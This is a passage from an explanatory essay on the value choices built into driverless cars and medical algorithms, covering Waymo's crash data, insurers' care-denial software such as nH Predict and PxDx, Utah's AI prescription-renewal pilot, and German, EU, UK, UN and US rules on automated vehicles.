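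*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurers' institute, is an independent study that covers fewer miles. The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded those that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of them to the police, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

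Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. A ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
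| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The overall result is strong, since even the top of the interval means 60% fewer crashes, and it broadly agrees with Waymo's own analysis. A car that often brakes for nothing should be hit from behind more often than one driven by a human, but the figures show no sign of that. Waymo seems to have avoided many collisions without the frequent needless stops that Uber feared.

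The evidence about people outside vehicles is much weaker. With only three cyclist crashes, the rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. More miles have reduced the uncertainty. Waymo's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles, found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo now puts these reductions at 93%, 86% and 82% on its data page. But the independent study covers less than a fifth of those miles, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the latest figures.

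Deaths are rarer still. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance is only weak evidence. Even 271 million miles is not yet enough for the company to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Other companies are harder to judge. US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police. Without its mileage, the researchers couldn't tell whether its crash rate was high or low. Companies can also black out parts of their crash descriptions, and have removed some descriptions entirely.

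### Who bears the remaining risk

A lower average crash rate can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In the earlier imagined case, two carmakers prevented the same number of deaths, but most of the remaining deaths with one maker's cars were of pedestrians. Waymo's figures allow a rough check for such a shift. Its percentages imply that its cars had about seven injury crashes with pedestrians, nine with cyclists and eight with motorcyclists, where human drivers would have had about 94, 65 and 44. These groups were involved in about 13% of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, against 20% of those expected from human drivers. By Waymo's own numbers, its cars did not become safer by shifting risk to people outside them.

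Good safety figures don't show how the software weighs a passenger's safety against a cyclist's. A car that rarely gets into dangerous situations would have good figures for everyone, even if it favoured its passengers in the few cases where their safety conflicted with someone else's.

Of the 64 crashes in the independent study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. This helps explain why the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers, since an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. It also changes the moral question, because an empty car endangers only people outside it, who get no ride in return. Teoh and colleagues add that the public benefit could shrink or even reverse if robotaxis increase traffic.

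The gains also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on two crashes. San Francisco residents deciding whether they want the cars on their streets should give the local figure more weight than the average.

Choosing what to compare self-driving cars with is another value judgement. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats them is safer than the way people actually drive, but not necessarily as safe as it could be. Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing Waymo's expensive sensors with an ageing fleet mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. If they are right, a city might get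 much of the benefit from ordinary new cars. The average driver is still a reasonable standard for someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi, because the alternative is a typical human driver.

### School buses, roadworks and emergency scenes

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, welcomed the independent study. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". This is sound advice about crash rates, but some of Waymo's most serious problems barely appear in those rates, because a car can endanger people without hitting them.

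American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, because a child might step into the road and can't judge whether a car has detected them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software to correct the behaviour. Crash statistics don't include this kind of violation if no child steps out. In 2026 the NTSB also began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, according to Teoh and colleagues.

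Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that by July 2026 Waymo had issued another recall, covering thousands of vehicles, and suspended motorway trips because its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. Road workers were presumably most at risk, but Waymo's main safety comparison would not have counted them because it excludes motorways.

A driverless car can create danger by stopping at an emergency scene. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, pointed out that crews don't bring extra people to move the cars. Stopping when unsure is usually safe for a robotaxi's passengers and the people near it, but if the car blocks an ambulance, it may endanger a patient several streets away. No crash report would connect that patient's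 worse outcome to the car.

Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants makers to list such situations in advance and demonstrate what their cars will do in each. He also wants them to define what a remote helper may authorise and when a police officer can override the car. NHTSA is planning its first standards for how driverless cars behave, but for now it handles each problem through investigations and recalls. Waymo therefore decides how its cars respond to a stopped bus or an ambulance until enough people complain for NHTSA to step in.

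## What medical systems in use show

People who complain about a robotaxi have usually seen it do something wrong, but a patient whom a hospital's software ranks too low for extra help is unlikely to know, because hospitals don't usually notify the people they leave out. Finding out which values were built into a medical system, and who chose them, has often required researchers, journalists or lawyers with access to internal records.

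### Predicting cost instead of need

Care-management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a nurse who phones between appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers score patients with software and offer places to those with high scores. Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors examined one algorithm widely used in the United States. Its users wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the algorithm predicted which patients would cost the most.

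Researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients who had the same score from an algorithm. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, explain that less money is spent on Black patients' care, so an algorithm that uses cost to measure need underestimates how ill they are.

In a hypothetical example, a health system spends $2,000 a year on each of a white patient's chronic conditions and $1,500 on each of a Black patient's. If the programme admits anyone with a predicted yearly cost of at least $12,000, a white patient qualifies with six conditions, but a Black patient needs eight.

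The cost predictions in this example are already perfectly accurate, so improving them wouldn't help. Zhang and Zhang suggest correcting biased algorithms with more diverse training data, but more records of Black patients would only give this one more data on how little hospitals spend on them. Obermeyer and his co-authors found that changing the target does help, because more Black patients qualified when the algorithm predicted illness instead of cost. But illness also has to be measured by a proxy. Counting chronic conditions, for example, gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure and misses undiagnosed conditions.

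The developers presumably chose cost because insurers already record it for every patient. It's a sensible target for planning a budget, but a poor one for deciding who gets a nurse. Patients had no say in this, and probably few knew they had a score. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had the same patients' scores and health records. Owners rarely release such data, so other software could contain the same mistake without outsiders noticing.

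### An eye test without an eye doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness. The system determines whether the patient should see a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs first. An ordinary clinic can therefore test people who might never have made a separate appointment with an eye doctor.

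The maker of such a system chooses the cut-off at which it refers a patient, and the regulator decides whether the resulting accuracy is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take the test and 100 of them need a specialist. With a low cut-off, the system finds 95 of the 100 but also refers 180 people who don't need it. With a higher cut-off, it finds 85 and refers 70 people needlessly. The low cut-off finds ten more cases but makes 110 more needless referrals, so it is better only if missing a case is more than 11 times as bad as a needless referral. Whether it is that bad is a moral judgement, as with the biopsy threshold.

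The maker has accepted liability for the system's performance, which gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. Liability may also influence the cut-off for referral, because a patient who goes blind after a missed diagnosis is far more likely to sue than one who sees a specialist unnecessarily. A maker worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to set the cut-off so that the system refers too many people. The extra referrals protect patients' sight, but they are less welcome to someone who lives three hours from the nearest specialist.

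Patients can refuse the test and ask for an ordinary examination, but they can't change the cut-off. Birch and his co-authors object to this kind of arrangement.

### Predicting how long a patient will need care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now have a Medicare Advantage plan instead, run by a private insurer that receives a fixed payment for each member. The insurer saves money when it pays for less care. Members often need its approval before moving from a hospital to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, and the insurer can later stop paying for the stay.

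NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, built nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient should need. It compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The newsletter also describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

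A prediction of this kind describes what happened to similar people. Suppose five patients of the same age with the same fracture need 10, 14, 17, 20 and 29 days. The average is 18, and no single number could predict all five stays well. If the insurer stops paying after 18 days, two patients lose coverage before they have recovered. For a single patient, a 1% target would allow a difference of about four hours on an 18-day stay. Managers decided to treat a prediction as a limit, and a more accurate program would not have changed that decision.

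### What the plaintiffs allege

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that its policies covered.

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that the program has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that ended in the patient's favour, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the figure how many of the other denials were wrong.

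Federal law blocked several of the claims in the case, but those for breach of contract survived, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their claims, and the plaintiffs say it used software instead. The court will therefore consider whether UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides, and may never have to consider whether a predicted number of days is a fair way to limit care.

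UnitedHealth replies that the plaintiffs start from the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has left that dispute for later. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. But the company does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. Unless that changes, the plaintiffs will be able to read what employees wrote about nH Predict but not examine the program itself the way Obermeyer and his co-authors examined the cost algorithm.

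In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they were promised. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

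Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. In August 2025 a judge let its members pursue claims including fraud and breach of contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The members allege that Humana didn't tell them it used AI software in coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the members until 15 October 2026 to file their class motion and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. Neither court has decided whether the main allegations are true.

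Judges have sometimes ruled for individual patients. Ross and Herman, journalists at the health news site STAT, describe a patient named Walter whose insurer stopped paying for her treatment when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment.

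### What investigators found

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has better figures than the 90% in the lawsuit. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

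Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21 times. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every unappealed denial was right, about 17% of denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure was 95%. This range can't be narrowed with the data, but HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed.

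NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures include denials by both people and software, so they don't show that nH Predict caused any of them. They also concern patients trying to get into a facility, whereas Lokken was already receiving care when his coverage ended.

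*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on insurers' internal documents. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model that sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, denials rose because the model found evidence that the original reviews had missed. That may be true, but an overly strict model would also have increased denials. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

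Records from CVS, another large insurer, show a value choice more clearly. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests the company thought it should deny. Where an insurer sets the decision threshold depends on how it weighs two errors. An unnecessary stay costs it a lot of money, while a wrongful denial costs it little unless the patient appeals. The patient would weigh those errors very differently. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early, or to correct only the mistakes that were likely to cost it money.

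People can produce the same result without software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which it stressed to its reviewers how expensive these hospitals are. The Senate investigators could not tell how much Humana relied on automation to deny requests, but they considered the insurers' figures troubling whether software or people had made the decisions. It is hard to blame any one design choice for a patient's lost coverage, because the prediction, the staff targets and the reviewers' training could all have contributed.

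Members had no part in choosing what these programs predicted or how closely staff had to follow the predictions. They could appeal only after the insurer had refused to pay, often while they were still recovering.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections.

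The pilot's scope is fairly cautious. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The pilot excludes high-risk drugs. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug, chooses a pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The software then checks for reasons the drug might be unsafe and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

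Somebody has to decide how uncertain the software must be before it refers a case to a doctor. Too many referrals would defeat the purpose of the pilot, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor may have a stroke. But if the software refers too few cases, it could leave someone on a drug that has become dangerous because their kidneys are failing. Patients can choose whether to use the service, but they have no say in this threshold.

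Physicians check the software's output for the first 250 patients. This should catch common errors but may miss rare ones. Even if none of the 250 patients was harmed, the true rate of harm could, with 95% confidence, be as high as 1.2%, or about one patient in 83, and a service for common chronic diseases could soon have thousands of users.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals, about 65 of which a physician would not have approved. Two doctors would sometimes disagree about a renewal too, so it's hard to judge whether 65 is a lot without knowing how often they do. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, which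 has an interest in a good result. The state has since started an independent review.

Utah also had little independent evidence about the software before the pilot began. A study that Doctronic released in July 2025 impressed the state's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company's system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care consultations by video or phone, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99% of cases. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints. Someone renewing a prescription for depression may have no new complaint, and the main danger is that something has changed and nobody has asked about it.

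Some of the strongest objections came from the state's own experts. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the office running the pilot in April 2026, after the launch had raised safety concerns. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that physicians and other clinicians in charge of licensing say the pilot blindsided them. They object partly to who made the decision. These clinicians judge whether a doctor's prescribing is acceptable, but a different part of the state government had agreed to suspend the conduct rules for a machine that also prescribes.

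The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. The office weighed the advantages of having the record against the information clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is reasonable if a hurried clinic would have approved the same request without opening the file. However, a doctor who knows the patient may remember something that no form covers, and a state could reasonably expect more from a machine that will repeat the same oversight for every patient.

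### Whether doctors check the machine

The plan for the first 250 patients in Utah depends on doctors really checking each renewal. Insurers also point to human reviewers when critics accuse them of leaving decisions to software. A doctor's approval protects the patient only if the doctor would notice a mistake.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to reject claims without opening patients' files. In two months they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica cited and InsuranceNewsNet summarised in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. If these figures are right, the doctors can't have exercised medical judgement about individual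 patients.

Cigna calls the report misleading and says the lawsuits that followed are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works. In its answer to one of them, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The distinction hardly matters to a patient, because a doctor who approves a list in seconds adds very little, whatever produced the list. In March 2025 a judge dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the named plaintiffs but let other parts of the case continue (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

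Employers can also discourage careful review without forbidding it. When UnitedHealthcare approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" in 2021, a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence, but the system had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. Some of the time saved had surely been wasted on searching through files. The Senate investigators nevertheless worry that reviewers may feel pressure to accept a program's recommendations without checking them, even if the program can only approve requests. A naviHealth employee who faced discipline for departing from the predicted number of days would have had a strong reason to accept the prediction.

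Doctors don't always defer to software. Zhang and Zhang suggest that doctors may be more averse to medical AI than patients are, because they dislike relying on conclusions they can't explain. The physicians in Utah rejected about one in 11 recommended renewals. But they were in a closely watched trial of their own employer's product, and a busy doctor might check less.

The physicians' 91% agreement rate also doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. Suppose the software recommends 100 renewals and the physicians agree with 91 and reject nine, all of them unsafe. If those are the only unsafe renewals, the physicians have caught every error. If 20 are unsafe, 11 patients receive a drug they shouldn't.

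Testers could tell these cases apart by adding clearly unsafe renewal requests for invented patients and counting how many the physicians reject. These requests would need to appear at random among real ones on an ordinary working day, with someone ready to cancel any prescription that got through. Utah's independent reviewers could run this test before physicians stop checking every renewal.

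## What codes and laws say about who decides

Utah's reviewers can choose whether to run a test like that, unless a law requires one. Since 2017, governments and international bodies have written many rules for self-driving cars and medical AI. Each set of rules gives somebody authority over value judgments, sometimes by leaving them open.

The main texts differ in legal force. Companies can ignore an advisory code, but a manufacturer can't sell a car in Europe unless it meets the approval rules.

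| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission's 20 rules | June 2017 | Advice |
| EU expert group's 20 recommendations | September 2020 | Advice |
| World Health Organization guidance on AI for health | June 2021 | Advice |
| German law on autonomous driving | July 2021 | Binding |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | August 2022, amended March 2026 | Binding for the approval of fully automated vehicles |
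| UK Automated Vehicles Act | May 2024 | Binding, but taking effect in stages |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Binding, with some duties postponed |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | June 2026 | Depends on each country |

### Germany's commission and its law

The German transport ministry set up an ethics commission in 2016 and published its 20 rules the following year. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the 14-member commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. Executives from Daimler and Volkswagen also served, as did the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, but no member came from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation.

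Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, which fits what the Moral Machine's users wanted. Rule 9 conflicts with their preference for the young, because it forbids distinguishing between possible victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another. This reflects German constitutional law. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects.

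The commission was less clear about how much the number of people harmed should matter. Rule 9 allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, and the commission thought this could be justified if it lowered everyone's risk equally before anyone knew who the victims would be. Its members did not fully agree on this, and the condition is hard to meet. Suppose a rule that minimises casualties cuts a pedestrian's yearly risk of death from ten in a million to five, and a passenger's from ten to nine. Both are safer, but the pedestrian benefits more, and it is unclear whether the commission would accept that.

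Rule 9 adds that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. In the virtual-reality study by Faulhaber and colleagues, most participants made a similar sacrifice when they drove onto the pavement and hit one adult to save a larger group.

Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, later worked with industry experts and researchers on more detailed advice. In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) say that lawmakers should consult the people affected and then decide which fundamental rights take priority when rights conflict. Their advice on overrides addresses one such conflict, and would give the person in the car less control as the car becomes more capable. Up to Level 3, they would let the driver take control at any time. At Level 4, they would allow this only when it doesn't undermine the car's safety, perhaps after a delay, and at Level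 5 they see no need for an override.

Germany made part of the code binding in July 2021 with a law that allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. The columnist Marvin Tort explains that a human "technical supervisor" must be able to monitor the vehicle and intervene, even from outside it. The law also requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

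The law does not mention how many people are at risk, so a carmaker has to decide whether its car should steer towards one person to avoid five. The federal authority that approves the car has no statutory rule to check that decision against.

### European recommendations and approval rules

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission said that a car's behaviour in a dilemma should follow from general principles about how to share risk, and that the public should take part in choosing those principles. The group did not recommend programming the public's survey answers into cars, though surveys by its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, had found that people want others to drive casualty-minimising cars.

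The group also wanted cars to correct existing inequalities on the road. Suppose cyclists make up 5% of traffic but suffer 15% of serious injuries. Cars could give cyclists more room than other vehicles until their share of injuries is closer to their share of traffic. This advice would have helped with the cyclist on the narrow road, but somebody still has to decide how much delay is justified.

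Two years later, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel along a fixed route or park themselves in certain car parks. Like the German law, its technical requirements forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable. The car also must not put protecting its occupants ahead of protecting people outside it. This second requirement seems to rule out any ethical knob setting that favours the passenger, including the 0.6 in the example from Contissa and colleagues.

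Outside such emergencies, the main test is whether the risk is "unreasonable". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally defined this as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. This definition combines the risks to both groups. Suppose human drivers would kill 20 passengers and 20 pedestrians in some area, and a maker's automated cars would kill two passengers and 30 pedestrians. The cars would pass because total deaths would fall from 40 to 32, even though pedestrian deaths would rise by half. The requirement to protect people outside the car might not prevent this if the car's speed or poor sensors caused the extra deaths.

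The manufacturer fills in much of what the rules leave open. In its application, it must declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, set out its acceptance criteria and explain how it chose its test scenarios. An approval authority then assesses the evidence. The regulation counts "gap acceptance and overtaking" as part of the driving task, so it covers the car behind the cyclist, but the manufacturer proposes how that car should behave.

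The definition may change. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 and removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles authorities could approve. The amendment also adapted several definitions to the UN's rules, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

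Before Britain wrote its law on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales compared three possible safety standards. The vehicles could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some of those consulted thought all three were too low.

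The first and third sound similar but can give different results. Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers are careful and have two injury crashes per million miles, while the other ten are reckless and have 20. The average is 3.8. An automated vehicle with three injury crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but would have 50% more crashes than a careful one.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. Ministers must consult groups representing road users and the industry, so pedestrians and cyclists have at least a formal way to be heard.

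The Act leaves most of the value choices to those principles. In their consultation, the law commissions also asked how fairly the vehicles would distribute risk. Comparing the vehicles with careful drivers doesn't answer that question, since a careful driver can still pass cyclists too closely. The principles could require makers to show that no group of road users becomes less safe. In summer 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

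### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum's members include countries outside Europe, such as China, Japan and the United States.

There are two texts because countries approve cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to this regulation, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries object, and a country that objects does not have to apply it. The other text, Global Technical Regulation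 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars. Each country decides whether to adopt it, and one that can't do so explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The central requirement is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules ask manufacturers for four main things:

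1. A safety management system, which is the company's process for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it.
2. Evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads.
3. A safety case, a structured argument, backed by that evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.
4. Monitoring after release, with reports to the authorities about dangerous events.

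Under these requirements, the maker is the first to decide what counts as acceptably safe. A session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, likewise found no numerical performance requirements.

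A comparison with a human driver can also set too low a standard. An earlier UN rule for automated lane-keeping uses models of a driver who reacts to danger by braking, and treats crashes that this driver couldn't have avoided as unpreventable. Suppose the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 30 metres to stop. This driver would hit a child who ran out 25 metres ahead, so a regulator might excuse a machine that did the same. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard could stop in about 17 metres. A rule that requires a machine to perform "at least" as well as a human driver allows this better performance but doesn't require it.

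In Sidley's summary of the draft, the closest thing to a clause on dilemmas is a requirement that, when the system can't avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity." This would rule out Uber's choice not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The requirement is less useful when a car must hit either a cyclist or a wall, because it doesn't specify whose injuries count or how to compare a likely broken arm with a small chance of death.

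Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A British paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs, an index of the working papers, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching method of assessment. Another paper, from Japan, raises the problem that end-to-end systems' decisions are difficult to reconstruct after a crash. A proposal in SAE's *ADS* (2026) would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision during its road tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show what it had done about the cause before approval.

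The people who attend these meetings now hold much of the practical authority. Canada, France and Japan chair a new workshop on applying the rules, and its secretaries come from an association of vehicle inspectors and the international carmakers' association. Road safety campaigners take part in related meetings. The European Transport Safety Council, for example, joined four countries in proposing that a system should stop the car safely if a driver doesn't take over in time. A determined campaign group can therefore influence the rules, but ordinary pedestrians are unlikely to know the meetings exist.

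To protect pedestrians' autonomy, Lütge and colleagues want cars to signal to pedestrians that they have been detected and what the car will do next. Japan has proposed a lamp that would show when an automated system is driving, and in surveys in four countries, about 70% of people support making automated and human driving distinguishable from outside the car. Such signals would help pedestrians decide whether to cross, but would not let them decide how much risk the car should take while they are crossing.

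### American plans

The United States has no federal law on how driverless cars should behave. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would require safety cases, give NHTSA more authority over driverless cars, and override state bans on making them. By spring 2026 it had passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 and was waiting for the full committee to consider it, according to The National Law Review. A rival Senate bill focuses more on limiting where the cars may drive.

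NHTSA is working on its own standards after the problems with school buses and construction zones. It plans to list "behavioral competencies" with a test for each, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". This approach is very different from a safety case because each test needs a pass mark. If NHTSA tested how cars overtake cyclists, for example, it would have to publish a minimum gap and defend it.

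For now the agency is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters cover emergency crews, roadworks, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. No chapter title mentions dividing risk between passengers and other people, though the chapter on behavioural competencies could address it.

NHTSA has also proposed allowing driverless cars without brake pedals. A pedal gives passengers a simple way to override the car. Removing it could prevent dangerous interference by passengers, but they would then depend entirely on the manufacturer's settings and any stop button the manufacturer provides.

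### How liability moves the choice to makers

An injured person normally sues the driver. If nobody was driving, they may sue the manufacturer, the software developer or the company running the fleet. The National Law Review says courts increasingly treat the automated driving system as a product, so an algorithm that fails to predict a pedestrian's path can count as a defect, just as a faulty brake does.

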